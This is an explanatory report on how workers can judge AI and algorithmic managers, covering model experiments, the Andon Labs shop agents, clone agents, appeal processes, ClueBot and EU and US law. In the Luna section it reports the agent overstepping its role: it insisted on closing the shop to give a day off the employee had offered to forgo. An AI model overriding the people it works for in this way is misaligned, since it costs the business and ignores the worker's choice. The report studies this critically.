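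Suppose Priya, a hypothetical analyst, would enjoy writing a report 50 points more than her usual work, but an AI would write it 10 points more accurately. At people's exchange rate of 3.46 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy, her enjoyment is worth 50 ÷ 3.46 = 14.5 points of accuracy, which is 4.5 more than the AI's advantage. If the offset is zero, a participant would choose Priya with probability σ(0.09 × 4.5) = σ(0.4), or about 60%.

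At an exchange rate of 5, Priya's enjoyment and the AI's accuracy count equally, and a manager with a higher rate would lean towards giving the AI the report. Eight of the 21 models gave enjoyment significantly less weight than people did, with average rates from about 4 to 25. Priya's enjoyment is worth 12.5 points at a rate of 4, so she probably gets the report, but only 2 points at a rate of 25, so the AI gets it. Five models gave enjoyment significantly more weight, and the remaining eight did not clearly differ from people.

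People cared more about sparing the employee an unpleasant project than about giving her a pleasant one. Their exchange rate was 3.01 for projects she would like less than her usual work and 4.05 for projects she would like more. Eighteen models also treated the two cases differently, but six of them put more weight on giving her a pleasant project. Grok 4.20 considered enjoyment mainly when the employee would dislike a project, so it would rarely give Priya a report she wanted to write if the AI could write it better.

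### When the project matters more

In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues told another 600 people whether each project had low, medium or high stakes for the organisation. People gave enjoyment less weight relative to accuracy as the stakes rose. The table applies the resulting exchange rates to Priya's report, again with an offset of zero.

| Stakes | People's exchange rate | Value of Priya's enjoyment, in accuracy points | After her 10-point disadvantage | Who is favoured |
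|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.96 | 16.9 | +6.9 | Priya |
| Medium | 4.03 | 12.4 | +2.4 | Priya |
| High | 6.11 | 8.2 | −1.8 | The AI |

All 21 models shifted in the same direction as people, most of them much further. Seventeen models gave enjoyment more weight than people did when stakes were low, and 19 gave it less when stakes were high. Between low and high stakes, the exchange rate rose by about 3 points for people and by a median of 18 points for the models.

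At high stakes, 11 models had exchange rates above 20. At those rates, the more accurate worker should always get the project, because the smallest gap in accuracy was 5 points and even the maximum enjoyment of 100 is worth less than that. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never let enjoyment override accuracy at high stakes.

A worker could easily trust such a manager too much. If a model takes Priya's preferences into account on dozens of low-stakes projects, she may expect it to do the same on a high-stakes one, where it may ignore them completely. Her employer also decides which projects count as high-stakes, because the instructions defined stakes by a project's importance to the organisation. A company that described every project as critical might therefore get a manager that gives less weight to workers' preferences, without changing the model or its tone.

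Priya couldn't learn the exchange rate by talking to the model. Models with rates of 4 and 25 can both write a reply that thanks her for her interest and gives a sensible reason for the decision. She would have to compare many decisions and know how accurate the AI was in each, and her employer could replace the model before she finished. Rates varied widely even among models from the same developer.

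The experiment doesn't show how models behave in a real workplace, where someone has to estimate how much a worker would enjoy a project and a model might guess badly. The researchers treated each project as a separate decision about a randomly chosen worker, so neither people nor models had to account for the risk that an unhappy worker would leave. They also didn't test whether an employer's instructions could change how much weight a model gives to enjoyment. Enjoyment is only one of a worker's interests, so a model that gives it a lot of weight could still set unsafe targets or recommend low pay.

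### Whose interests the model serves

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should treat the people it deals with. It distinguishes between operators, the businesses that build products on the model, and users, the people who talk to it. Claude should treat an operator's instructions much as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against their basic interests. For example, Claude should not help an operator discriminate illegally against users, and should not deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks.

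The constitution also covers people who are neither operators nor users. Claude should treat them decently and not harm or deceive them on someone else's behalf, but it does not work for them or take their instructions as orders.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions similarly. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer (the business that builds on the model), and then the user's. It also aims to prevent serious harm to users and others.

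As of January 2026, neither document had a separate category for someone the model manages. If Priya messages a Claude-based manager to ask for a day off, she is probably a user, because the constitution assigns that role by a person's place in the conversation. If the same model later uses her sales figures to rank her for redundancy, she is a third party, because she isn't part of that conversation. She may therefore have the fewest protections in the decision that affects her most.

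A worker can't expect an AI manager to take her side, even when she is its user. Her employer can tell it to refuse leave in December, and refusing would not work against her basic interests the way lying to her would. Under the developers' documents, the model should pursue the employer's goals while being honest with workers and avoiding serious harm to them. But these documents describe what developers want, and a model may behave differently.

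*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same priority mathematically in its proposal for an AI manager that divides a project among human and AI workers. The manager's reward depends on the client's goals, such as cost, speed and quality, with penalties for breaking rules. Each worker has a separate reward. A worker's exhaustion would therefore affect the manager's reward only if it affected the work, the client cared about it or a rule protected against it.

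Rules may not be enough if an AI manager can't follow them under pressure. Masters and colleagues tested managers based on GPT-5 on 20 simulated projects. The managers could not reliably finish the work quickly while obeying the constraints. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but limits on working hours will still sometimes conflict with deadlines.

### Luna and Mona

Andon Labs, an AI research startup in San Francisco, has put language models in charge of two small businesses. An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm, where it advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and hired them (Euronews, 2026). Luna, which runs on a version of Claude, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lab gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna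 hired the staff and set the opening hours.

Felix Johnson, one of the first people Luna hired, had been wary because of AI recruitment scams. Moneywise reports that he came out of the interview impressed and "a little jarred".

Both managers were lenient. They approved all 26 leave requests they received, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. One of Luna's employees asked for a day off to attend a friend's graduation. When nobody could cover the shift, the employee offered to work after all, but Luna insisted on giving the day off, and the shop stayed closed. Mona offered one job candidate more money than the candidate had asked for.

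Luna's leniency probably came from the model's training, since no report says that Andon Labs asked for it and closing a shop is unlikely to raise profits. Workers had good reason to believe that Luna would grant their requests, but granting requests isn't the same as looking after workers. Another employee, who was saving for a car, asked to work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed. The lab's staff then overruled it because, Huxiu says, local labour law forbids working seven days in a row.

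### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), and Luna kept forgiving the employee. When another late arrival delayed opening by an hour and a half, Luna replied by telling the employee to relax and stay safe, Huxiu reports.

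Luna recommended dismissal only after people at the lab asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. The lab's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Stan reports that Luna had given progressive warnings for months and arranged extra training. Huxiu says that Luna never sent a formal warning, and that it proposed the dismissal after people told it the employee had already received one. Both accounts could be true if Luna's warnings were informal.

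An employee who had been late a dozen times without consequences had strong evidence that Luna tolerated lateness. Luna did tolerate it as long as it did not have the handbook, but the employee could not tell from this what Luna would do when somebody reminded it of the handbook. Human managers also change their minds when a superior steps in. But Luna went from reassurance to dismissal because of a handbook it had written itself, and the employee had no way of knowing that Luna had lost track of it.

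Workers could also misjudge how much of the management was Luna's. Andon Labs said that people intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which cites Time. But people also intervened when Luna forgave a late employee, which is neither illegal nor unethical. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) thought they seemed to have led Luna to the firing decision, and the lab acknowledges that it had to remind Luna to act.

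The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that language models will fire people on their own initiative. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. An employee interviewed by Pirate Wires confirmed the firing, but most of the details come from the lab, which benefits from the publicity. Workers there also had less to fear than most, because the lab formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

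Petersson worries that future models will be less forgiving, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals ruthlessly. If he is right, what Luna's staff have learned about working for an AI could mislead them as soon as the lab installs a new model, even if the name, tone and handbook stay the same.

### Copies of a human manager

Some executives have begun using AI copies of themselves to attend meetings and answer staff. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) call these copies "manager clone agents" in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*. A clone learns from a manager's messages and past decisions, and may copy the manager's face and voice. They held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote short stories about working with the clones and then discussed them.

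Workers hoped a clone would be easier to reach than a busy manager. One said asking it a question would feel less daunting than sending a "cold email". She had struggled to explain her visa to a manager, who then had to explain it to human resources. Participants thought a clone could pass on such details without losing any. Another worker liked the idea of a boss that never lost its temper. Participants also thought people might ask a clone for things they wouldn't dare ask a manager for in person.

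The workers mostly feared losing what a clone would replace. One, at an internet company, said weekly updates and casual chats with her boss were chances to make the impression she needed for a promotion. Others said they would feel unworthy of a manager's time if she sent a clone to a one-to-one meeting. Two said they might not be able to tell whether a message came from the manager or the clone.

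Workers also expected to take the blame for a clone's mistakes. One said that if she followed its advice and the work went wrong, "I'm probably the one who takes the fall." In Lee's interviews with people who already had AI systems at work, staff felt they had to justify departing from the system's output. A worker who faces both pressures may follow advice she doubts and still be held responsible for it.

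Participants in a study by Hu and colleagues thought workers would trust an AI clone of a manager more if they already trusted the manager. They considered this trust fragile because it depends on the clone faithfully reflecting what the manager wants. One manager doubted that a clone could do this, arguing that nobody can put a lifetime of experience into a database.

The experiment by Collins and colleagues also suggests that an AI clone of a manager might learn the manager's jokes and turns of phrase but keep much of the underlying model's way of trading accuracy against enjoyment. Two clones of the same kind manager, built on different models, could then sound identical but assign work quite differently. Nobody appears to have tested this, but if it happens, the workers who know the manager best could be the most likely to trust the clone too much.

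The workshops show what people imagine could go right or wrong when a company introduces a clone, not what actually happens. No participant worked under a clone for the study, and workers discussed their fears with managers in the room. The researchers tried to limit the managers' influence by rotating who spoke first and encouraging workers to challenge the managers.

### Kind words from an AI

A language model can easily produce a sympathetic message, so it matters whether sympathy alone makes workers trust an AI manager. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies of a closely related question, whether people value a supportive message differently depending on who they think wrote it. The 6,282 participants read AI-written responses to emotional situations and rated them as more empathic and supportive when they were labeled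 as human-written. The difference came mainly from responses that expressed shared feeling and care.

This penalty for the AI label resembles the doubts about care that Li and Bitterly found among delivery riders. The penalty should partly protect workers from an AI manager that only sounds kind. One workshop participant said that a clone's simulated emotions could be unconvincing or even demotivating.

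The words still have value despite the penalty. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied both who wrote a reply to someone's problem and who the person thought had written it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI. The better wording had an effect even though nobody had acted on the problem.

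The two papers suggest that a warm AI manager could win some goodwill without treating workers any better, and would win more by writing under a human manager's name. But neither paper measured trust in an employer, and receiving sympathy from a stranger carries little risk. A worker who has just lost a shift may care less about how the message was worded.

How much a kind message should affect a worker's trust depends on when the model sends one. Luna reassured an employee when it forgave their lateness, but it also recommended a respectful and dignified ending when it proposed the dismissal, according to Huxiu. If a model writes equally kindly whether it grants or refuses a request, a kind message is no evidence of how it will treat her, just as Carla's correct payments were no evidence of how much her platform kept.

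## Which measures make trust more accurate

A company can explain its AI manager's decisions, let workers appeal them, or consult workers before installing the system. Any of these measures may raise trust, but that helps only if workers trusted the system less than it deserved. A measure makes trust more accurate if it helps workers tell good treatment from bad.

In an invented example, a warehouse system issues 100 warnings, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Staff accept some and dispute the rest. They are right when they accept a correct warning or dispute a wrong one.

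| | Correct warnings accepted | Wrong warnings accepted | Warnings judged rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Empty explanation | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 of 100 |
| Useful explanation | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 of 100 |

With the empty explanation, staff judge 68 of 100 warnings correctly instead of 50, but only because most of the warnings are correct. They accept 80% of correct warnings and 80% of wrong ones. If the system deteriorated until 80 of every 100 warnings were wrong, the same staff would judge only 32 correctly, while staff with the useful explanation would still judge 80 correctly. Researchers therefore need to compare how often people accept good decisions with how often they accept bad ones.

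### Explanations

Most experiments on explanations involve people taking advice from an AI, and many find that explanations make the advice more persuasive without making people better at spotting errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

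Explanations did help in one study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). People had to find the right exit from a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI also highlighted its route, because checking the route was easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, where people could check the answer themselves, the route made little difference.

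The same principle probably applies to a warning at work. A picker who is told "You scanned nothing between 14:05 and 14:22" can remember that the conveyor belt had broken down, but she has nothing to check if she is told only "Your productivity score has fallen."

People may trust an explanation that contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) tested this with a program that recommended meals. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, although the study had only 30 participants. *"How do I fool you?"* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed that selective explanations can also mislead people. A bail program used race and gender, and participants with legal knowledge were more willing to trust it when its explanation left those factors out.

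*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an experiment closer to evaluation at work. Students on an online course graded one another, and software adjusted the grades for bias. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read a short explanation of the adjustment. The explanation did not raise trust among those who also saw the raw grades. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whatever information they saw.

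Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for moderate transparency. That makes sense if the goal is to increase trust, but it may not make trust more accurate. The raw grades may have confused students, or they may have shown that classmates disagreed widely about the same work, which would be a good reason to trust the result less. The experiment did not compare students' trust with how accurate their grades were.

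Partial explanations can also lead workers to trust an AI manager too little, as may have happened with the Uber and Lyft drivers who attributed distant ride requests to errors.

The right explanation also depends on a person's role. Lee and colleagues found that doctors wanted explanations that helped them verify an AI's suggestion, while bankers needed reasons they could give customers whose loans the software had refused. Workers directed by an AI needed to see its patterns over time, as did the crew member who wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar.

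### Appeals that can change a decision

Human review can make trust more accurate by correcting errors, so that the system deserves more trust, or by showing workers how often the system is wrong. A review that does neither may still reassure people. The Chinese delivery riders who saw managers intervene trusted their system more, but Uber could not persuade an Amsterdam court that its reviewers' role was much more than symbolic.

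Mehmet, the London driver in the TUC's report, no longer trusts Uber's reviews of his complaints. Passengers with a flight to catch often ask him to take the motorway, which is longer but faster than the app's route, and he says Uber doesn't pay for the extra miles. When he complains, support staff promise to pass the matter to a specialised team. "They escalate the issue to kill it," he said. If he is right, his distrust is more accurate than the trust of a new driver who believes the promise.

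A reviewer needs enough information and authority to disagree with the software. In the OECD's survey, managers' most common concern about these tools was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and the second was that they couldn't follow the software's logic. A manager who can't follow the logic will find it hard to justify overruling a warning, especially if he has to answer for the result.

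The share of appeals that succeed does not show how well a company reviews appeals. A company that reverses 2% of its penalties on appeal may have accurate software, or it may have reviewers who reject almost everything. An independent reviewer could find out which by re-examining a random sample of the rejected appeals.

### How Wikipedia's editors changed a bot

Wikipedia's volunteers had unusually good evidence about the software that judged their work. In *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, Ostern and colleagues examined how Wikipedia approved ClueBot in 2010, a bot that removed edits it classed as vandalism, such as spam and profanity. The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders, according to Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026).

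Editors couldn't alter the bot, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could go back to the developers. The developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Leeds School of Business reports that these efforts led to fewer errors over time.

Much of the argument in Wikipedia's approval request for a new version of the bot, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), was about how to describe the error rate. The developers had first let the bot mistakenly remove up to 0.5% of legitimate edits, then cut the limit to 0.25% after early objections. An editor who had checked hundreds of the bot's removals found the new figure misleadingly low. He assumed that 10% of all edits were vandalism and that the bot caught 60% of the vandalism. On those assumptions, about one removal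 in 28 was a mistake.

Both figures were right. The developers divided the mistakes by the number of legitimate edits, while the editor divided them by the much smaller number of removals. Someone whose edit has just been removed needs the second figure, because it is the share of removals that were mistakes.

The developers later raised the bot's threshold for removing an edit, aiming for an error rate of 0.1%. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* estimates that the bot then caught about 40% of vandalism, down from 55%. The results below, for every 100,000 edits, combine these estimates with the editor's assumption about vandalism.

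| Limit on mistakes | Vandalism removed | Legitimate edits removed | Share of removals that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5,500 | 225 | 3.9%, or 1 in 25 |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 90 | 2.2%, or 1 in 45 |

The real figures were probably better, because further filters stopped some mistakes. But while the change saved 135 legitimate edits, it left another 1,500 acts of vandalism for people to find.

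The evidence for the new rate was weak at first. The developers reported that the bot now made no mistakes on a test set of 963 legitimate edits. But a bot with a true error rate of 0.25% would still have about a 9% chance of achieving the same result. The developers said they needed a larger set to calculate the threshold accurately.

The editor's calculation matters even more when misconduct is rare. Suppose a platform's fraud software catches 60% of drivers who cheat and wrongly accuses 0.25% of those who don't. If 1% of 100,000 drivers cheat, the software accuses 600 cheats and about 248 honest drivers. The company could truthfully say that its software wrongly accuses only one honest driver in 400, although 29% of the drivers it accuses are honest.

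### Appeals that people don't use

The bot did not remove the same person's edits to the same article twice in one day, so someone whose edit it had removed by mistake could make the edit again. One contributor said the warning hadn't made this clear, and found the procedure for reporting a mistake so daunting that he ignored it. The developers wanted to tell honest contributors about the rule but hadn't found a way to do it without also telling vandals.

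He also pointed out that any count of reported errors would leave out people like him. The developers replied that their rate didn't depend on reports, because it came from a random sample of edits that people had checked. An employer could measure its errors the same way. If it counts only successful appeals, it will miss the errors that workers were too busy, confused or frightened to report.

Wikipedia's editors had advantages that employees usually lack. Anyone could look up the bot's removals, and the committee that approved the bot was separate from the people who built it. Nobody's income depended on an edit, so editors could argue without risking much. Ostern and colleagues studied the debate and did not survey editors' trust, but the record shows that people tested the kind of assurance a company might give against actual decisions and got the system changed.

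### Consulting workers about the design

Wikipedia's editors argued about a bot that was already running, but employers can consult workers before installing a system, when it is cheaper to change. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD experiment on such consultation, in which workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory simulation of an algorithmic management system. The researchers altered the simulation in ways that affected productivity, which mattered to the firm, and job quality, which mattered to workers.

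Workers, managers and members of works councils, which represent employees in German firms, then discussed the design. According to the experiment, such consultation can lead participants to agree on a system they consider better for workers without losing the productivity gains.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the participants judged a simulation, and a design that looks good in a laboratory may work differently over a year of real shifts. Milanez calls for tests with more people, industries and countries. German works councils also have legal rights over some workplace technology, so managers there have more reason to compromise than managers who can ignore the staff's advice.

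Consultation could make trust more accurate by showing workers what the company gave up for their sake, which is hard to learn from correct payslips. But people may also trust a system simply because somebody asked for their opinion. To guard against this, the parties could write their agreement in terms workers can check later, such as a maximum number of items per hour. If the system then sets a target above that maximum, workers will have a clear reason to trust it less.

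Many consultations leave out the workers the software manages. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* notes that 63% of firms in the OECD's survey of managers said they consulted workers, but they mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and favours collective bargaining. Aloisi and De Stefano also want bargaining to cover a system's design and introduction, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence.

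*Algoritmen som chef*, a Swedish survey by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, found that warehouse workers under more algorithmic control reported more stress and less trust between themselves and their employer. It suggests that worker influence could prevent some of this harm. But this is based on a comparison of workers, and employers who listen to their staff may also treat them better in other ways. If they do, the workers' higher trust could be well deserved.

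### Data that workers collect

A company that publishes figures about itself chooses what to measure. Uber's weekly summary, for example, shows drivers only how fares were split on average. Workers who pool their records can choose their own questions and compare results across people and years.

Calacci and colleagues report that a Colorado union wanted such data after a bill on ride-hailing transparency failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had found the platforms' lobbyists more authoritative because the lobbyists could cite internal figures. Drivers had screenshots and stories, which platforms often dismiss as unrepresentative. The union then worked with the researchers on FairFare, which organisers said helped influence the wording and passage of a 2024 Colorado transparency law.

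Some apps help drivers work out their rates and find discrepancies in their pay. An older tool, Turkopticon, let workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the people who posted jobs there. The group Rideshare Drivers United analysed 12,000 rides by 55 drivers in California and found that the drivers earned $6.20 an hour after expenses.

Legal rights to personal data help, but Calacci and colleagues point out that these give each driver only her own records. Worker Info Exchange tried to combine many drivers' requests, but some platforms did not comply. Governments can also demand data directly, as New York and Chicago do by requiring ride-hailing companies to disclose trip data. Researchers have used such data to look for price discrimination, but the data contain little information about bonuses and other game-like features, or about how the algorithms work.

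Workers' own tools can't measure everything either. Drivers in Colorado suspected that platforms deliberately stopped them from qualifying for bonuses. Testing this would have meant screenshotting every offer within the 15 to 30 seconds it stayed on the screen, often while driving. The project studied Uber's share of fares instead, partly because it was easier to measure. A union may also publicise only the results that help its campaign, just as a company may.

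Independent auditors can check both sides if they can get the data. Many auditors rely on the company for records and access, and can't force it to act on their findings. Auditors paid by the company may also want to be hired again. The Oxford audit avoided relying on the company for data by using records that drivers had obtained under data-protection law.

An audit can give workers reason to trust a company more as well as less. The Colorado drivers, for example, had overestimated Uber's share. But the researchers did not survey the drivers again after showing them their results. A second survey could have shown whether drivers from whom Uber took a larger share ended up with higher estimates. A general message that Uber takes less than people think would not produce that pattern.

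### What European law lets workers find out

Three European laws give workers some of the information they need, but each has gaps.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it lets them find out or contest | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | How automated systems are used; human review of important decisions | Ordinary employees aren't covered |
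| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data a company processes | A copy of the data; the logic of important decisions made entirely by software, and a way to contest them | A harsh target can comply with it |
| AI Act | People affected by high-risk AI, including many systems used in employment | That an employer uses such a system, and its part in important decisions | Software outside its definition of AI isn't covered |

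The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's transparency duties for algorithms as the EU's first. Platforms must tell workers about their automated systems, and workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive's text requires platforms to disclose the main factors their systems consider and how much each one matters. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

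Those rules could have given the deactivated Uber drivers an explanation in weeks instead of years. But a directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for adopting them. Just before the deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia of the 27 member states had done so, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. About half of the others were debating legislation. Around 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

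The GDPR already applies throughout the EU and covers ordinary employees. It lets them contest important decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. This gives companies a reason to argue, as Uber did, that people make the decisions. The AI Act adds requirements for oversight and transparency, but Aloisi and De Stefano note that it leaves out some management software. For example, a scheduling program that follows rules written by hand may set someone's weekly hours without counting as AI.

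Workers can learn more from all three measures about how a system works than about whether it serves their interests. A picker, for example, might still have to meet an exhausting target after learning exactly how her employer calculates it.

The proposed Quality Jobs Act could extend some of the protections for platform workers to other employees. It would also cover remote work and the right to disconnect. Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) describes the act's chapter on algorithms in staff management as among the most important. At the end of November 2026, the Commission had not published the proposal but hoped to adopt it in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text.

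Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review and make employers suspend harmful systems. They would also require employers to assess risks before and during a system's use, and hold them responsible for software they buy from suppliers. Without this last rule, a worker who complains about a score may hear that the supplier designed it and her employer can't change it.

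### American states

The United States has no comparable federal law, so workers' rights depend on where they live. Washington State requires ride-hailing companies to disclose information about rides and provides support for deactivated drivers. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Workers can learn from such a notice that they have an AI manager, but not whether it makes good decisions.

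In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* suggests that states could instead prohibit excessive surveillance, data collection and automated decisions, which would protect workers who never read a notice.

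### Employers' objections

Employers can measure how often their systems are wrong by checking a random sample of decisions. They object that explanations and reviews are expensive, and a detailed review of every shift and route would be. ClueBot's three operators said they had no time to answer every reported mistake, and one complained that he was repeating himself to critics when he could have been improving the code. But if about 10% of penalties are mistaken, a random sample of roughly 860 is enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. The number is about the same whether the company issues 100,000 penalties a year or ten million. Employers can then keep full reviews for decisions that threaten someone's income.

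Another objection to openness is that people will game any rule they understand, and some do. Amazon workers exploited the way the system timed their scans, and freelancers bargained for perfect ratings. But secrecy stops honest workers from correcting mistakes. A company can often limit both problems by explaining individual decisions without publishing the rule behind them. Telling a driver which three trips looked fraudulent lets her produce her dashcam footage, but gives a cheat only part of the information needed to avoid detection. Openness is less risky when a measure is close to what the employer wants. If an app rewards undamaged, punctual deliveries, a courier who knows this can raise their score mainly by delivering parcels intact and on time.

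Companies also say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. She was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and a complex formula alone would not be enough. The company could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result. If it believed an explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

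Workers rarely need to see an AI manager's code to judge it. A driver can judge a platform's pay by comparing what she received for a ride with what the passenger paid, and a warehouse picker can judge a warning system by how often its warnings are wrong.
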